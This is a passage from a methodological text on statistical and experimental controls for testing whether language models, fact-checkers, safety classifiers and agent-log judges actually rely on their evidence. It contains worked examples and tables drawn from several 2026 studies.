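Now suppose that a second fact-checker is right on 70% of the claims, and that swapping the passages makes 60 of its correct verdicts wrong and 60 of its wrong verdicts correct. The swap changes 30% of its verdicts but leaves its accuracy at 70%, so a reader who looked only at accuracy might conclude that it ignores its passages.

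With two labels, every changed verdict goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so *b* + *c* counts all the changes. With three labels, a verdict can also change from one wrong label to another, which *b* + *c* misses, so the experimenter has to count changed verdicts directly.

### Small effects and null results

Suppose that in a third audit of 400 claims, the swap turns 14 correct verdicts wrong and 10 wrong verdicts right. Accuracy drops by 1 point with a standard error of 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points. This makes a 10-point loss very unlikely but doesn't prove that the swap had no effect, because the result is also compatible with a small gain or a loss of up to about 3.4 points.

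This interval is so narrow because the verdicts are paired. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give a standard error of 2.3 points for a fact-checker that starts at 88%. Repeating each run and averaging the answers can narrow the interval further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the paired difference between two models must be about 8 points to be statistically significant, and averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

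McNemar's test compares *b* with *c* and ignores the cases that did not change. If the swap had no effect on accuracy overall, each changed verdict would be equally likely to turn right or wrong, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 occurs in 54% of sets of 24 tosses, so it provides no evidence of an effect. For larger counts, one can calculate:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

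A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the split of 136 to 16 gives 94.7. For small counts, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favours a variant called the mid-*p* test, because the exact coin-toss calculation is too cautious.

McNemar's test checks for a change in accuracy, so it can miss reliance on the evidence. For the second fact-checker, *b* and *c* are equal, so the test shows no difference even though the swap changed 120 verdicts.

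The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment would probably find. By the usual convention, "probably" means an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level, which gives approximately:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

This is 3.4 points for the third audit. A real example is *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about long videos from a few frames. On 200 questions, choosing the frames carefully instead of spacing them evenly corrected 22 wrong answers but made 15 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 3.5 points. The minimum detectable effect was 8.5 points, larger than the gains of 1 to 5 points that such methods usually report. On all 900 questions, the gain was only 1.2 points. When Lin repeatedly drew 200 of the 900 questions at random, the gain became a loss in 36% of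 the draws.

An experimenter can argue that an effect is negligible by choosing a margin and checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within it. For the third audit, this interval runs from −1.0 to 3.0 points, inside a margin of 5 points either way. Lin's frame-selection method also passed this check with a 5-point margin but failed with a 3-point one. The margin is a judgement about which effects matter, so it is best set before looking at the results.

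A model can give different verdicts on the same input. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran identical prompts several times on five language models, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of the repeated verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. The 24 changed verdicts in the third audit are 6% of the total, which is within that range, so the swap might not have caused any of them. An experimenter can check by running the original input twice and subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of change after the swap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check in its method, along with positive controls and margins fixed in advance.

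The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If an experimenter tries five donors for each of 400 claims, the 2,000 results contain less information than results for 2,000 different claims would. The usual remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole claims, each with all its donors.

### Checking that the test could have found something

Lin's paper also shows how a null result can come from a bug. In an earlier version of the work, a program meant to add speech transcripts to the prompts for 400 video clips added nothing, because nobody had made transcripts for those clips, and it gave no warning. As a result, the transcripts appeared to have no effect on whether any answer was correct. With real transcripts, accuracy fell by 10 points on one set of clips and 13 on the other. Logging the length of the added text or running a positive control would have revealed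 the mistake.

The rerun also showed that moving the same transcripts from after the question to before it eliminated the 10-point loss in the first set, but the loss remained in the second. The clips in the second set were silent surveillance footage, and the transcription program had invented speech for most of them, often "thank you for watching".

Different positive controls check different parts of an experiment. A keyword program that searches the passages for "denied" can confirm that the altered text reaches the input, but not that the model can use the relevant kind of evidence. To test that, the experimenter has to give the model evidence that should change its verdict.

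### Names and evidence in drug development

*Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) combined most of these controls in one audit. Its main task has 286 cases, each pairing a disease with a gene that a drug might target. The model, Claude Opus 5, had to predict whether a drug programme for that pair had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. The researchers gave it a dossier of mostly genetic data, after removing anything derived from the outcome. In one condition, they replaced the names of the gene, the disease and the data sources with meaningless codes and left every number unchanged.

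| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 78.3% |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 53.1% |
| Names without the dossier | 83.6% |
| Always the more common outcome | 52.1% |

Hiding the names lowered accuracy by 25.2 points, while deleting the dossier raised it by 5.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.5). The reported standard error and McNemar result imply that the deletion corrected 19 predictions and made 4 correct ones wrong, so it changed only 8% of the verdicts.

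The model could have used the names to judge from its knowledge of biology which drugs were promising, or to remember which programmes had advanced. To find out which, Brilli and Georgila ran a recall probe in which they removed the dossier and the prediction task, asked the model what was on record about each pair, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model gave a substantive answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. Its predictions without the dossier were right on 84.9% of the same pairs, and the two sets of answers agreed on 93.7% of them.

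A knowledgeable biologist might also guess many of these outcomes, so the probe had the model state how many programmes the source database listed for each pair. Commercial record-keeping, rather than biology, determines this number. Across 218 numerical answers, the model's numbers and the recorded ones had a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. The model had evidently retained some information from the records, or from the public trial registries that partly overlap with them.

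This doesn't prove that memory determined any particular prediction. In a test planned in advance, predictions were not significantly more accurate for the pairs the model recognised. Hiding the names also removes context that could help a model interpret the numbers, so the 25.2 points are an upper limit on what recognition contributed. Brilli and Georgila tried to restore the context by describing each gene's function without naming it, but the model could identify the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions.

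The dossier may have contained little useful evidence, so the low score with hidden names does not establish that the model cannot reason from a dossier. In a small evidence-only baseline, a classifier trained on 17 genetic features was right on 49.5% of the cases, slightly worse than always giving the more common outcome. Using only whether the programme had a rare-disease designation was more accurate, at 58.2%.

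As a positive control, the researchers gave the model a line of text that stated the correct outcome 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.2%, and the model followed the line in 99% of cases. When the line had no relation to the outcome, the model followed it every time and scored 47.9%. The experiment could therefore detect when the model used a plain statement. Brilli and Georgila acknowledge that following one explicit line is much easier than combining weak clues from a whole dossier, so the control doesn't show that the experiment would have detected the model combining such clues.

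Another control was a placebo in which each case received the dossier from a different case. If the content of the dossier mattered, the wrong one should have lowered accuracy more than the right one. But the right dossier, the wrong one and one with scrambled numbers all lowered accuracy compared with no dossier. The placebo failed as a test because the original dossiers had so little signal that swapping them mostly replaced one set of noise with another.

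This is why Brilli and Georgila argue that deletion alone cannot establish that a model uses the content of its evidence. Deleting the dossier also shortened the prompt, changed its format and removed the option of consulting that block. The model may have done better because the dossier's content had misled it or because any block of that kind would have distracted it. A placebo can separate these explanations only if the original evidence is known to be informative.

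### Removing the passage a little at a time

Brilli and Georgila found more informative evidence in LitQA2, which pairs questions about findings in biology papers with the key passage for each question. For 96 questions, they hid a growing share of the words in the passages other than names. At each step, they compared a version that included the names with one that left them out.

| Words hidden in the passage | With names | Names hidden | Cost of hiding names |
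|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

With the full passage, hiding the names did not change whether any of the 96 answers was correct, but it could still lower accuracy on other questions. If hiding the names changed the correctness of 3.1% of answers in general, a sample of this size would show no changes about 5% of the time, so the paper gives 3.1 points as the upper limit on the loss.

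A difference of zero between the two scores could also mean that the questions were too easy for one to appear. This probably doesn't fully explain the trend, because in the row with 66% hidden, neither score is near 100% and the difference is clearly larger than in the row above. The increase across all four steps is significant (*p* = 0.004), but it was measured with only one way of choosing which words to hide.

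The results suggest that the model relied on names mainly when the passage did not settle the question. Four other sets of published questions fit this pattern. On 21 questions that included the DNA or protein sequences needed to answer them, hiding the names did not lower accuracy. On 147 questions that gave little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, hiding the names lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 8.2%, about the level of chance.

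Brilli and Georgila treat the LitQA2 comparisons as their primary results because these vary the passage and the names separately. They treat the clinical comparisons as supporting evidence. They ran about 40 statistical tests in total, so about two should be significant at the 5% level even if none of the effects were real.

### Judges that look for an agent's mistake

Language models also judge the work of AI agents. The judge reads the log of a failed run and names the step where the agent went wrong. This should require comparing steps, as in a run where an agent playing a text game declares a book ready to be placed, but an earlier step shows that it never found the book. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports an audit of three benchmarks for such judges, and its most detailed experiments use 311 runs of this game-playing agent. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each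 run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one of the run's 30 steps.

The audit began with restricted inputs:

| Predictor | Input | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word classifier | Each step in isolation | 100% |
| The same classifier | Each step in isolation, without the agent's reasoning | 21.2% |
| Rule that picks the last step with reasoning | Only whether each step has reasoning | 99.7% |
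| GPT-4.1 | The whole run | 58.8% |

The rule works because of an artifact in the benchmark, whose software resumed the run after inserting the error but recorded no further reasoning, so the reasoning almost always stops at the faulty step. The classifier does not need this cue, because it still found 95.2% of the errors in a second agent system, where the reasoning usually continues to the end of the run. It did this by reading the reasoning in each step separately. The inserted errors may leave traces in the wording, or the mistake may be plain enough to recognise from the faulty step alone.

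The researchers tested whether the judges use the end of the reasoning as a cue. They kept the error in place and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible text about the task, which moved the end of the reasoning to step 30.

| Judge | Loss of accuracy when the cue moved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the benchmark, two training runs | 35.7 and 30.9 |
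| Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on the benchmark, two training runs | 97.7 and 99.0 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude did not follow the cue. None of their 361 correct answers about the faulty step moved to step 30 after the change. The fine-tuned judges had scored at least 99.7% before the change, 41 points above GPT-4.1, but much of that success depended on where the reasoning stopped. The added text alone could explain some of the judges' drop in score, but the word classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points.

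When the cue was moved to step 30, each fine-tuned judge moved at most 26 of its 310 answers there, and most of the wrong answers went to other steps after the error. Counting only the answers at step 30 would have suggested that the cue hardly mattered. Also scoring accuracy showed that the judges depended on it.

Another benchmark in the audit gives a real example of differences cancelling out, here between two predictors. A word classifier that reads one turn of the log at a time and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were the same, so each found 46 that the other missed. The classifier did better on errors that the benchmark's creators had inserted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 did better on mistakes that agents had made naturally (54.5% against 20.0%). A different mix of the two kinds of error would have ranked one predictor above the other.

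Looking only at cases that a simple rule gets wrong can also mislead. On 168 runs of a video-analysis agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors missed by a rule that always picks the final step. But it missed 39 errors that the rule found, so the rule found more errors overall.

### Safety classifiers with a written policy

Some safety classifiers receive a written policy and decide whether a message or an AI agent's behaviour violates it. The policy serves as the evidence, because the same message may violate one company's rules and comply with another's. Experimenters can remove or swap the policy to test whether the classifier uses it.

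Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested a filter that should stop programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to coding assistants. They gave the same model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, three different instructions and 927 test messages:

| Instruction | Sensitive messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The full policy | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| One line naming the possible decisions | 60.1% | 1.6% |
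| Wikipedia text as long as the policy | 59.2% | 13.8% |

The Wikipedia text controls for prompt length. The filter stopped no more sensitive messages with it than with the single line, so Park and colleagues reasonably conclude that the policy's content matters. But the policy file also contains formatting instructions and twelve worked examples, so its rules may not account for the whole difference. The Wikipedia text had an effect of its own, raising the rate of false alarms from 1.6% to 13.8%.

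In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave three models a list of rules and a conversation to check. When they removed the whole list, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, because the models called almost everything safe. The researchers also tried removing only the rule that an unsafe conversation had broken, which makes "safe" the correct verdict if no remaining rule covers the same behaviour. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for this task, switched only 36% of the time.

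DynaGuard therefore seems to need a policy to label anything unsafe, but its labels often don't depend on which rules the policy contains. Reordering the rules alone also lowered its accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2% on average. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is less certain because Qwen3-4B did poorly at identifying violations even with the full policy, and a model that tends to answer "safe" will pass this test more easily.

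Weng and colleagues instead swapped the policy given to judges that read logs of AI agents and decided whether the behaviour was safe. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. As a control, they reworded a policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. They also subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between identical runs.

| Judge | Changed between identical runs | Changed by rewording, beyond that rate | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
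|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 changed from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected. This is strong evidence that the judges use the policy. For every judge, the change of meaning had at least four times the effect of rewording, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges respond to both with comparable strength. Rewording is still a problem for a benchmark that ranks models by small differences, because moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed between identical runs.

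The direction of the changes does not show that they were correct. Human annotators labelled the logs under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for half of the logs in the main sample from this benchmark. If the same was true of the 200 logs in this experiment, DeepSeek changed its verdict on more logs than the annotators did.

A test can also count correct behaviour as a failure to follow the policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two models to decide, without a policy, whether to allow or remove posts. They then supplied a stricter or more permissive policy and measured how often this reversed the verdicts that the policy might affect. For Llama-3.1-8B and health claims, the stricter policy reversed 10.2% of the decisions to allow a claim. The paper calls the remaining 89.8% "inertia".

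But the stricter policy still allows claims that mainstream medicine supports, so the model was right to keep allowing the true ones. It changed its decision on only 6.1% of these, which partly explains the low figure. The false claims are better evidence of resistance because the policy forbids them. Llama changed its decision on only 17.2% of the false claims it had first allowed.

The same problem affects their finding that fine-tuning can make a model less obedient. After training on labels from a strict hate-speech policy, Llama reversed 21.3% of its decisions to allow a post, compared with 48.0% when it had the policy only in its prompt. The decline was concentrated in posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which the strict policy allows, so keeping the original verdict was correct. The training may therefore have improved the model in the cases that lowered its score.

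### What each pattern leaves open

The table lists common patterns across the controls and some explanations that fit each one. The last column gives a test that could help distinguish those explanations.

| Result | Explanations that remain possible | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| The case-only baseline is strong, but swapping the evidence changes many verdicts | The model copies a label from the evidence, or combines the evidence with the case | Swap the cases too, or calculate the additive projection |
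| The case-only baseline is strong, and swapping the evidence changes few verdicts | The model relies on the case or stored knowledge, the donors support the same verdicts, or the new evidence never reached the model | Run a positive control and check the correct labels of the new pairs |
| Removing the evidence changes little, but swapping it changes a lot | The model uses evidence when it has some and otherwise falls back on stored knowledge, or the case repeats what the evidence says | Edit the evidence, and report cases that the model gets wrong without it separately |
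| Removing the evidence changes a lot, but swapping it changes little | The gap confuses the model, or the donors are too similar to the original evidence | Use neutral text of the same length, and choose different donors |
| Removing the evidence improves accuracy | The content is misleading, or the extra text is a distraction | Use a placebo in place of evidence known to be informative |
| Accuracy stays the same, but many verdicts change | The evidence helps and harms equally often, or the verdicts vary between runs | Repeat the run with the original input |
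| Removing all the evidence matters, but removing the decisive part does not | The model reacts to the presence of evidence, or the remaining text still settles the case | Check the remaining text, then edit the decisive part to state the opposite |
| Hiding names lowers accuracy although the evidence remains | The model recalls facts about the names, or needs them to interpret the evidence | Run a recall probe, and vary how much the evidence reveals |
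| The full-input model scores at chance | The model is too weak, or the labels do not follow from the input | Try a stronger model before testing reliance |

Lin's paper contains an example of the third pattern. A model that answers questions about videos of musical performances scored 82.1% with the correct soundtrack and 80.9% with silence, a difference that could be due to chance. With the soundtrack of another video, it scored 77.5%. The swap showed that the model was using the sound, even though removing it had made little difference.

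*Governed Deduction* (2026) illustrates the last pattern. Its task is to decide whether a policy permits a premise to be used in a given step of an argument. Models trained on either part of the input alone, or on both, got exactly 928 of 1,856 cases right, which is chance level. The model trained on both parts got the same score when the researchers scrambled one of them. A hand-written program that applied the policy got every case right, so the input did determine the labels. Because the learned model was already at chance, scrambling its input could not show whether it relied on either part.

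Real results can also combine several patterns. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that judges whether an answer to a medical question meets a written criterion. A classifier given only the criterion predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. The judge might be ignoring the answers, but if some criteria are harder to meet than others, the verdicts of a judge that assessed the answers carefully would also be predictable.

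Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested the judge directly. They had another model, Mistral-7B, write pairs of answers, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected for 37.7% of 493 pairs. In a second test, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

These low rates suggest that the judge often fails to compare the answer with the criterion, but they do not suggest that it ignores the answers. If the 37.7% counts only reversals in the right direction, a judge whose two verdicts were unrelated to the answers could reach at most 25%. Mistral may also account for part of the shortfall, since a small model can write an answer that does not actually violate the criterion. The researchers checked the pairs qualitatively, but having medical experts label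 each answer without seeing the intended label would show how many of the failures came from the judge.

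## Training models to pass the controls

If a fact-checking model keeps its verdicts when its evidence is removed, the developer can turn the failed control into training data. The usual method is to copy a training example, remove or swap the evidence in the copy, change the copy's label to the default label, and train on both versions. Guessing the verdict from the claim alone then counts as an error, unlike in Hase and colleagues' method, which kept the original labels.

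Models trained this way usually do very well when the experimenter repeats the control. This result is weaker evidence than it would have been before the training, because the control now resembles the training task. Suppose a fact-checking model would answer "refuted" from memory to the claim that Shakira is Canadian. The table shows four rules the model might learn from altered examples, and the verdict each rule gives with different passages. Under every rule but the last, the model answers from memory whenever it doesn't abstain.

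| Rule the model might learn | No passage | Los Angeles County is the most populous in the USA | Shakira is a Colombian singer | Shakira holds a Canadian passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if there is no passage | Not enough information | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Abstain if the passage does not mention Shakira | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refuted | Refuted |
| Abstain if the passage does not mention Canada | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refuted |
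| Follow what the passage establishes | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Supported |

All four rules pass a removed-evidence control and three of them pass a swap with random donors, but the developer wanted only the fourth.

### Training on swapped pairs

Elazar and colleagues created training data using the same premise swap as in their test of attentiveness, the share of non-neutral predictions that change after a swap. They paired hypotheses with premises from other, randomly chosen examples, labelled the new pairs "neutral", and added them to the original training set. On MNLI, this raised attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3%.

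The augmentation gave the model examples of unrelated pairs, which MNLI mostly lacks. But the model could reach 99.7% by answering "neutral" whenever the two texts share little vocabulary, and for related pairs it could keep relying on the wording of the hypothesis as before. The unchanged accuracy fits this explanation, but it also fits a model that already used most related premises well and only needed to learn how to label unrelated pairs. The accuracy of 89.3% is far above what a model can reach from the hypotheses alone, so the model must have used the premises, but it did so before the augmentation too.

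### Training on deleted evidence

REAL, the training method of Deng and colleagues, uses harder examples. It deletes only the sentences that settle a claim and leaves the rest of the document in place, so the remaining text is still about the right subject. Each training claim then appears twice, and the loss has a term for each version:

loss = −log P(correct label and its evidence | claim, full document) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, document without the evidence)

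Suppose a model gives the right output a probability of 0.9 with the full document but abstains with a probability of 0.1 after the deletion. With natural logarithms, its loss under REAL is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. Standard fine-tuning includes only the first term, so its loss would be just 0.11. Raising the probability of abstaining to 0.9 would cut the REAL loss to 0.21.

FEVER's annotations are incomplete, so deleting the annotated evidence would sometimes leave a decisive sentence in place, and training would then penalize a correct verdict. Deng and colleagues had three other language models look for further evidence and added the sentences that a majority picked.

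Llama-3.1-8B was trained on FEVER and tested on FEVER and three other datasets. Immediate sensitivity measures how much accuracy a model loses when the sentences it cites are deleted.

| Test set | Accuracy, standard fine-tuning | Accuracy, REAL | Immediate sensitivity, standard | Immediate sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2% | 95.7% | 10.8 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 90.0% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 92.2 |
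| Check-COVID | 87.9% | 88.9% | 9.2 | 92.6 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% | 74.9% | 3.9 | 95.6 |

The FEVER row shows how little accuracy reveals about a model's reliance on evidence. Two versions of one model are almost equally accurate, but without its cited evidence one abandons nearly every verdict, while the other keeps about nine in ten. REAL had a similar effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, raising its sensitivity on FEVER from 60.0 without special training to 99.0.

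Deng and colleagues write that the stronger dependence on evidence does not reduce performance. That is true in comparison with the models without special training, but on Climate-FEVER, REAL scores almost ten points below standard fine-tuning. This dataset supplies isolated sentences from several sources instead of a whole document. A model that has learned to abstain may do so more often when the evidence is fragmentary, and this test counts every abstention as an error. Someone would have to read the passages to tell how many of the lost points were mistakes and how many were reasonable caution.

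The comparison also lacks a useful control, because the standard model was trained without examples of abstaining. A third model, fine-tuned with the same number of abstentions but on unrelated passages, would show how much of the gain comes from deleting the decisive sentences and how much from training on abstentions at all.

The near-perfect sensitivity on FEVER is close to a measure of how well the model learned its training task. The trained model cites 86% of the annotated evidence, so deleting what it cites produces nearly the same input as the deletions in training. The other three datasets cover different subjects but use the same kind of deletion.

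A model could therefore have learned to notice that text is missing. In Deng and colleagues' example, the decisive sentence is the first one in an article about the band Queen, and the article looks odd without it because it no longer introduces its subject. The simplest test is to delete a sentence that has no bearing on the claim. A model that looks for gaps will then abstain instead of keeping its verdict, even though the evidence that decides the claim is still there.

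*When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) applies a related method to models that answer questions about medical images. It removes the evidence the question requires, which may be the relevant content of the whole image, one region of a retina, or the pixels that show a surgical instrument. A teacher model first answers with the original image and with the altered one, and the difference in its support for the answer becomes a target for a smaller student model. Training penalizes the student if its own support drops by less than the teacher's, but not if it drops by more.

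That one-sided penalty makes sense if the main concern is a student that ignores the image. But a student that loses confidence whenever it detects a mask, whatever the mask covers, would satisfy the constraint. The paper describes the contrast as dependence on evidence "under the specified intervention", which is a suitably narrow interpretation.

### Evidence for the wrong state and evidence merely on topic

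The chest X-ray verifier has to judge the patient as well as the evidence, so its training data need more than one kind of negative example. *Case-Grounded Evidence Verification* builds them automatically. A radiology report has a section of findings, which becomes the case, and a section of conclusions, from which a program reads whether a condition such as cardiomegaly is present or absent. Another program sorts sentences from Radiopaedia into those that support the presence of the condition, those that support its absence, and those that support neither. The training examples then follow this scheme, here for a patient with an enlarged heart:

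| Claim | Evidence | Label | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly is present | Supports its presence | Supported | 17% |
| Cardiomegaly is absent | Supports its absence | Not supported | 21% |
| Cardiomegaly is present | On topic or irrelevant, supports neither | Not supported | 31% |
| Cardiomegaly is absent | On topic or irrelevant, supports neither | Not supported | 31% |

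The second row is the evidence for the wrong state, which agrees with the claim but not with the patient.

The researchers trained one verifier on 14,173 examples and tested it on 2,565 others from different patients. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen supported example higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

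| Input to the verifier | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report, evidence and claim | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| Evidence from articles held out of training | 97.2% | 77.9% |
| Evidence and claim, no report | 82.6% | 62.8% |
| Report and claim, no evidence | 59.9% | 32.2% |
| Evidence swapped at random | 55.6% | 29.8% |

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that the collapse under removal and swapping indicates "genuine evidence dependence". They are right in the sense that the verifier relies on the evidence. Its scores change a great deal when the evidence changes, and its F1 after swapping is about what a program that passed every claim would get.

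They also conclude that the case alone cannot solve the task, but the experiment does not establish this. The runs they call baselines, one without a report and one without evidence, both use the full verifier with one field left empty, so they are removal controls and not retrained models. On this test set, a rule that knew each patient's true condition, passed every claim that fits it and ignored the evidence would reach an AUROC of about 81%. The findings don't always reveal the condition, so a model trained on the case alone would probably do worse than that, but it could do much better than 59.9%.

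Without the report, the verifier got an F1 of 62.8% and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported examples) of 87.5%. A rule that passed every claim whose evidence matches it, regardless of the patient, would get 62.9% and 87.6% on this test set, because it would accept all the supported examples and all those with evidence for the wrong state. So even without the report, the verifier evidently separates supporting sentences from the rest almost perfectly.

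The verifier may not need to understand the evidence sentences to pass the controls. In the training data, evidence that a finding is present or absent always comes with the claim it supports. For example, the claim that cardiomegaly is present is never paired with a sentence that supports its absence. A verifier could therefore learn to recognize sentences that support either state, and check the claim against the report without ever comparing it with the evidence. Its performance would still collapse under a random swap, because most of the swapped-in sentences support nothing. Pairing a correct claim with evidence for the opposite state would be a good test, since the verifier should reject that pair.

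The way the program sorts sentences adds to this doubt. As one example of evidence that an effusion (fluid around the lung) is *absent*, the paper gives a sentence about an ultrasound sign "specific for the identification of a pleural effusion". A model that learns to accept such a sentence has learned the program's classification, which does not always match whether the sentence supports the claim.

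Changing the source of the evidence gives a partial check. The main test uses Radiopaedia articles that also supplied the training data, and each condition has only about 115 sorted sentences on average, so the same sentences must have recurred many times in training. With evidence from new articles, the verifier's AUROC hardly changed, but AUPRC, which is more sensitive to unsupported claims among the highest scores, fell from 87.8% to 74.2%. Other language models trained on the same data differed greatly:

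| Model | AUPRC, familiar articles | AUPRC, new articles |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 87.8% | 74.2% |
| Flan-T5-large | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| BiomedBERT | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Longformer | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| ELECTRA-large | 77.1% | 25.5% |

Guessing would give about 17%. Longformer nearly matched the best model on familiar articles but lost most of its skill on new ones, as one would expect if it had partly memorised which sentences count as support. The main verifier's AUPRC fell to 78.1% on reports from another hospital dataset, CheXpert-Plus, and to 61.2% when both the reports and the articles were new.

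### Whether the skill transfers

All these methods may teach a model to detect missing or mismatched text without teaching it to judge whether evidence is sufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested for this in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. In their protocol, NEI-CAP, they record how the evidence for each "not enough information" example was made, then train a model on examples made one way and test it on examples made another way.

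They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims checked against research abstracts, and made insufficient evidence in five ways:

- **Placeholder:** a fixed marker in place of any evidence.
- **Random:** text unrelated to the claim.
- **Position-biased:** sentences that do not settle the claim, always from a predictable place.
- **Near miss:** text that a keyword search ranks highly for the claim but that does not settle it.
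- **Cited document:** a sentence from a paper cited for the claim, but not one that settles it.

Every version of the test set had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted ones and 61 with insufficient evidence, and only the evidence for the last group changed. A DeBERTa model trained with placeholders had a perfect F1 for "not enough information" when the test set also used placeholders, but an F1 of zero when the test set used near misses or sentences from cited documents. The same happened with RoBERTa and SciBERT, in all 15 training runs.

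Near misses sometimes do settle a claim, so two annotators checked 250 candidates from the two harder groups. They rejected 10.8% as supported, refuted, ambiguous or invalid. Qiu and colleagues kept 54 of the approved examples for a test in which abstaining is always right. These are DeBERTa's results:

| Insufficient evidence in training | Correct abstentions on the 54 checked examples |
|---|---|
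| Placeholder | 0% |
| Position-biased | 0% |
| Random | 21.6% |
| Mixture of those three | 17.8% |
| Cited document | 67.9% |
| Near miss | 69.1% |
| Mixture of near miss and cited document | 77.0% |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5% |

The placeholder result is dramatic but not very surprising, because real text in that training set always came with a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", so the model was never trained to abstain when given real text. The result for random text matters more, because swaps supply random text and FEVER's training data often use it too. A model trained only on such examples called 57% of the checked examples "supported", apparently because it treated related passages as supporting ones.

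Elazar and colleagues' augmented model might not fail as badly, because they added swapped pairs to a dataset that already had neutral pairs on a shared topic. The DeBERTa model trained on random text had no related but insufficient examples. REAL and the X-ray verifier also trained on some text that was on topic but insufficient. NEI-CAP's mixtures suggest that such variety helps a great deal.

Fine-tuning can also destroy a skill that a model already had. Without any training on the task, the language model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 96% of the 54 examples. It abstained too often, on 45% of a test set where abstaining was correct for 34.5%, but it often distinguished related evidence from sufficient evidence. After fine-tuning with placeholders, it abstained on 1% of the 54. After fine-tuning with all five kinds, it abstained on 86% and was better at recognising refuted claims. Teaching a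 capable model to abstain when a field is empty could therefore make it worse at handling poor search results.

With 54 examples, the test can distinguish 0% from 69% but not 68% from 69%, and most of the experiments use scientific claims and small models. The five kinds of evidence also differ in length and in how many words they share with the claim, which may explain part of the failure to transfer. However, Qiu and colleagues found the same collapse when moving from placeholders to related evidence on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset of claims that take several articles to check.

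### Testing on forms left out of training

The best answer to the objection is to keep some forms of missing or altered evidence out of training and use them only in the final test. Testing on new claims, articles or hospitals is not enough, because a model can handle all of them with the shortcut it learned. NEI-CAP's 91.5% does not come from such a test, since the model had trained on every kind of evidence it was tested on.

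For the methods above, suitable tests might be:

| Training method | What the model practised | Forms to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with swapped pairs | Texts on unrelated topics | A premise on the same topic that leaves the hypothesis open |
| REAL | Documents without the decisive sentences | A complete article on a closely related subject, and a document without an irrelevant sentence |
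| X-ray verifier | Sentences that support neither state, and evidence for the wrong state with a matching claim | A correct claim with evidence for the opposite state |

Some of the held-out forms should have a correct answer other than the default label. Otherwise, a model that abstains whenever an input looks unusual would pass every test. For example, deleting an irrelevant sentence or rewording the passage should not change the verdict, but making the passage state the opposite should reverse it.

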